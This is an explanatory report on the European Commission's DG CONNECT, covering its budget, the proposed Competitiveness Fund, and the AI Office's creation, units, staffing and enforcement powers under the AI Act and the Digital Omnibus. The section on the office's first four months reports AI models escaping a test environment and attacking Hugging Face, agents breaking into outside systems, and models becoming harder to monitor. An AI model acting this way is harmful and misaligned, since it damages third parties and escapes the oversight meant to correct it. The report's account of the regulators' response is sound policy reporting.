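|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 1,539 | 1,784 | 1,637 |
| Payments | 1,334 | 1,741 | 1,489 |

The amount available for payments grew during the year mainly because of €289 million in "assigned revenue", money given for a fixed purpose, such as contributions from non-EU countries that take part in a research programme. Of the €252 million it left unspent, the department carried €250 million over to the next year and lost €2 million.

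The equivalent document for the department today is the European Commission's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026), published on 16 June 2026. It covers the spending for which one director-general is responsible, whereas the 2011 line covers a policy area in the EU budget. Grants paid by an executive agency belong in the agency's own report, even if DG CONNECT designed the programme. Transfers to a joint undertaking count as payments by the department, although the joint undertaking then chooses the projects.

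The portfolio has changed as well. The 2011 line predates the Digital Europe Programme and the digital part of the Connecting Europe Facility, and prices have risen since. The difference between the two years' totals therefore does not show how much the department has grown. A fair comparison would cover the same programmes in both years, include the money that agencies spent on them, and adjust for inflation.

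### The proposed Competitiveness Fund

How the department is funded may change again in 2028, when the EU's next long-term budget begins. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a European Competitiveness Fund, which would absorb the Digital Europe Programme, the digital part of the Connecting Europe Facility and several programmes from other departments. Digital technology would have its own section, or "window", with a proposed budget of about €51.5 billion over seven years. The MEDIA programme would move to AgoraEU, a new fund for culture and civil society.

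The main argument for the fund is that good European research often fails to reach the market. A company might now receive a research grant from Horizon Europe, the current EU research programme, and then have to apply to Digital Europe under different rules to put the result to use. According to the evaluation of Digital Europe, there will be a "fast track" between the two stages. Horizon Europe would remain a separate programme, but its structure would be closely linked to the fund.

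The proposal would provide far more money for DG CONNECT's subjects, but the department would probably have less control over it. The Digital Europe programme has its own law, its own budget and six objectives. A digital window in a larger fund would share rules with defence, health and clean industry, and the Commission could move money between these fields more easily. That would help if a technology suddenly became urgent, as AI did during the current budget period, but digital projects could lose money when another field had a stronger claim. Parliament and the Council must still agree on the fund, and both can change the amounts.

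## How AI moved to the centre of the department's work

In 2012 DG CONNECT funded research on robots but had no unit with artificial intelligence in its name. AI now has its own directorate, the AI Office, with powers over the companies that make the most advanced models. The subject has clearly become more central by its place on the organisation chart, the legal powers attached to it and the staff who work on it. The department's spending on AI is harder to judge, because much of the money is in budget lines with other names.

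### From a robotics unit to Directorate A

On the European Commission's draft organisation chart of April 2012, the closest thing to an AI team was unit A.2, Robotics, in Luxembourg. It funded research and had no law to enforce.

Lucilla Sioli, who now leads the AI Office, headed unit F.4, Knowledge Base, in a different part of the department. She is an economist with doctorates from Southampton and the Catholic University of Milan, and has been an EU official since 1997, according to *European Artificial Intelligence Office*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. She came to AI through economic and industrial policy rather than the robotics programme.

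AI first appeared in a unit's name after the 2016 reorganisation, when the robotics team became "Robotics and Artificial Intelligence". By the early 2020s it was also in the name of a directorate, Artificial Intelligence and Digital Industry, which Sioli led. The directorate had one unit for AI research and another for AI policy, but it still had other work, including microelectronics.

Table.Media's *AI Office* (May 2024) reported that the Commission was turning Directorate A into the AI Office. Sioli would lead it, and Kilian Gross, who had run the AI policy unit, would take over its most important unit. The change took effect on 16 June. Chips were part of Directorate A in 2012 but have since moved to Directorate C, which Gross now leads.

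The AI Office is one of DG CONNECT's ten directorates, though its name suggests a separate agency. Its head reports to Roberto Viola, the director-general, and its staff are Commission staff.

### What each policy step added

The Commission's first AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, came out in April 2018. It mainly expanded the department's existing work of funding AI, raising AI spending under Horizon 2020 to €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020. It also led the department to bring together a group of 52 outside experts to advise on ethics and investment. The Coordinated Plan of December 2018 added regular work with national governments, which agreed to draw up their own AI strategies.

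In April 2019 the Commission's communication *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* endorsed the expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, technical safety and transparency. With this communication, the department began setting voluntary standards for companies.

The White Paper of February 2020 proposed binding rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications, and more support for research and adoption. More than 1,200 organisations and individuals responded to the consultation. In April 2021 the Commission turned the proposed rules into a draft law, the AI Act, and DG CONNECT became its main negotiator on AI with the Parliament and the Council.

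The Commission's 2021 proposal would have given the department only a small role in enforcement. National authorities were to do nearly all of it, while the Commission chaired a board to coordinate them. The draft also had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and power chatbots. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations, and the Parliament and the Council added rules for such models. They also made the Commission responsible for enforcing those rules, which became the AI Office's most important power.

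On 24 January 2024, before the final votes on the AI Act, the Commission adopted a decision creating the AI Office inside DG CONNECT. The decision listed the office's tasks, but its powers over companies came from the Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### Two kinds of work in one office

The AI Office began with five units and had added a sixth, for health, by mid-2025. The table takes the unit names from the European Commission's *European AI Office* and the descriptions of their tasks from TechRepublic's *What is the EU's AI Office?*, BABL AI's *European Commission Establishes AI Office to Lead in Safe and Trustworthy AI* and EUbusiness.

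| Unit | Main work | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and Compliance | Consistent application of the AI Act, investigations, sanctions | Enforcement |
| AI Safety | Identifying serious risks from advanced models, developing tests | Enforcement |
| Excellence in AI and Robotics | Funding research and new applications of generative AI | Promotion |
| AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | AI strategy, investment trends, help for companies adopting AI | Promotion |
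| AI for Societal Good | International projects in areas such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis | Promotion |
| AI in Health and Life Science | Use of AI in medicine and biology | Promotion |

The two kinds of work overlap somewhat. The innovation unit, for instance, also supports regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new systems under an authority's supervision. But the two differ as much as research funding and telecoms regulation did in DG XIII. A company can decline a grant, but one that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must answer the office's questions, and officials may have to conclude that a product should be taken off the market.

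The Commission planned from the start for the AI Office to have more than 140 staff, as CDE Almería's *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* notes. The target date was reportedly the end of 2025. One year after the launch, data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* reported more than 100 staff. The Commission's page on the office still gave "more than 125" after May 2026. According to Agence Europe, however, Virkkunen told a Polish member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140. The page may have been out of date; if not, the office reached its target several months late.

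More than 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work in its AI Safety unit. The office has about a sixth of the department's 2025 headcount, compared with the tenth it would have if staff were split evenly between ten directorates. By this measure, AI is one of the department's main subjects, although most of the staff still work on something else.

### Where the AI money is

The official share for AI in the Digital Europe Programme has fallen. The programme's 2021 law set aside about €2.1 billion of €7.6 billion, or 27%, for an objective that covers AI, cloud computing and data. Two years later the EU added semiconductors to the programme, funded partly with money from the other objectives. That left the AI objective with about €1.7 billion of €8.16 billion, or 20%, slightly less than supercomputing.

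These figures understate the spending on AI because the largest projects are classed as supercomputing. By October 2025 the EU had selected 19 AI factories, which combine a supercomputer suited to training AI models with technical help for start-ups and researchers. Their EU funding comes through the supercomputing joint undertaking, which is in Directorate C's policy area. The AI Office encourages companies to use the factories but does not control most of the money.

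Gigafactories would be much larger, with around 100,000 advanced chips each. In 2025 the Commission set out plans to raise €20 billion for up to five of them. That is nearly two and a half times Digital Europe's entire seven-year budget, so most of the money has to come from elsewhere, including national governments and private investors.

AI therefore plays a larger part in the department's spending than the 20% figure suggests, but no single percentage would be reliable, because the same supercomputer may train language models one week and run climate simulations the next.

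### Enforcement powers from August 2026

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Providers must document their models and have a policy for respecting copyright, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models, which the law treats as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

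Enforcement became possible on 2 August 2026. The law gives this task only to the Commission, which must entrust it to the AI Office. As Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out, a case can begin with an informal dialogue, followed by a formal request for documents or other information. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, the office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts. For an evaluation, the Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts.

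The Commission can then require the provider to comply with the law or reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is half the DSA's maximum, but losing access to the European market could cost a provider far more than the fine.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

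The AI Office's powers over AI models were already due to begin in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the office's remit to many of the systems that companies build with those models. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the new remit applied from 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

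The AI Office alone now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. If a company offers a chatbot based on its own model, for example, the office is responsible for both. A national authority supervises a CV-sorting tool that a recruitment firm builds on that model. The office is also responsible for AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

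Exceptions apply where a specialised authority already exists or the subject is especially sensitive. National authorities still supervise a system that a developer builds on its own model if the system concerns, for example, medical devices, critical infrastructure or the courts, or if a police force or border authority provides it.

For the systems in its remit, the office can carry out on-site inspections, accept binding commitments from companies and impose fines, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. National authorities can ask it to act, and it must tell them within four months whether it will. It may also set up an EU-level sandbox in which small companies have priority. The Commission's November 2025 proposal, in a copy from the Austrian Parliament, included a firmer plan for the office to open this sandbox from 2028.

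Some of the new remit will have little effect at first, because the same law postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. Until then the office can enforce other rules, such as the bans on certain practices and the requirement to tell people when they are dealing with a machine.

The extension to platforms also brought the office closer to the teams that enforce the DSA. Their work overlaps on ChatGPT, for example, which the Commission has designated a very large online search engine, so the DSA teams examine the risks of the service while the AI Office supervises the model. Officials may use information from one law's procedures to enforce the other only if the company agrees. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes a proposal by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface for the two teams to connect their risk assessments and develop a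 shared framework. Being in the same department should make this easier, but the legal limit on sharing information still applies.

### The first four months

The office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. In the requests, the office assumed that companies had used the year of preparation to write their documentation and either sign the code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the law, or find another way to comply. It asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so he knows the procedure firsthand but also has an interest in companies taking it seriously.

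The office also opened separate channels for complaints from the public, complaints from companies that build on others' models, and reports from whistleblowers. It appointed a lead scientific adviser, a post planned since 2024.

Its first serious test came from a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the July incident from a company blog post, according to an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

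On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents before (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details. According to a report cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes the companies had made to their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

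As far as is publicly known, the AI Office has only asked questions. That is a normal pace for the first months of a new law, and the first fine under the DSA took much longer. But according to Uuk's summary, The New York Times found that the legal status of the Hugging Face attack was unclear because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The office may therefore have the least power over a model before release, when its developer knows least about how it behaves.

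### Promoting and policing AI

An obvious objection to the AI Office is that it promotes the industry it polices. One unit could fund a European company's model while another investigates the same company, and both would report to Sioli. A severe decision might damage a project the office had presented as a success. Even without direct pressure, officials who work to help European AI companies catch up may hesitate to burden them.

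The Commission holds that the two tasks support each other. The European Commission's *AI Act* presents the law as part of a wider package with the AI factories and other support for innovation, on the grounds that people will use AI more if they can trust it. At a conference in autumn 2026, Virkkunen also argued that regulation can build the trust that innovation depends on. The older case for combining funding with regulation also applies, because the office needs technical knowledge to test models.

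This is a good answer to the claim that safety and growth are opposites, but it does not deal with the conflict of interest in individual cases. Separate units help a little, and the scientific panel helps more because its members are independent and can alert the office to a risk that officials would rather not pursue. The problem is also less acute for now than it might be, because the companies facing the most pressing questions are American and do not depend on EU grants.

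Political pressure may matter more than which department enforces the AI Act. The New York Times reported that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to strengthen regulation. Moving the enforcement units to another department would not change this, because the same commissioners would still make the important decisions. The Commission could move the units without a new AI law, since the Act leaves it free to organise its own services, but a fully independent regulator would need new legislation.

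### The size of the office

The other main objection is that the office has too few people. Just before the new powers began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. In September, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026) reported that eight think tanks had asked the Commission to increase the number to 160 by 2030.

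The Regulation and Compliance unit and the national authorities also enforce the AI Act, so some versions of this criticism are wrong to treat the 36 as the entire enforcement staff. The think tanks' target of 160 makes sense only for the safety team, because the office as a whole already has about 140 people.

In her reply to the Parliament, Virkkunen gave a slightly higher number, more than 40, and stressed that most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She added that ENISA provides support and that, from August, companies would have to answer requests for information. The office can also hire outside experts for evaluations.

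These are advantages, but 40 people is a small team for testing models from several of the world's richest companies, which release new ones every few months. The Commission appears to have aimed for about five times as many staff for the DSA. The AI Act also has no equivalent of the DSA's annual fee, although the Omnibus lets the office recover its costs from companies that don't comply.

The Omnibus also requires "adequate resources" for the office. The legislators added that this requirement does not affect the budget procedure, so the office still has to compete for posts each year.

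Criticism has also come from von der Leyen's own political camp. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the Parliament, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI. Three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the Parliament, wrote in an open letter to EU leaders that the strictest duties in the AI Act rely largely on what companies declare about their own models. They said the EU therefore needs the capacity to check those claims, including how much computing power a company used and how its model performed in tests. A few lawyers and policy officers can handle a request for information, but checking the answers takes engineers, computing power and access to the model.
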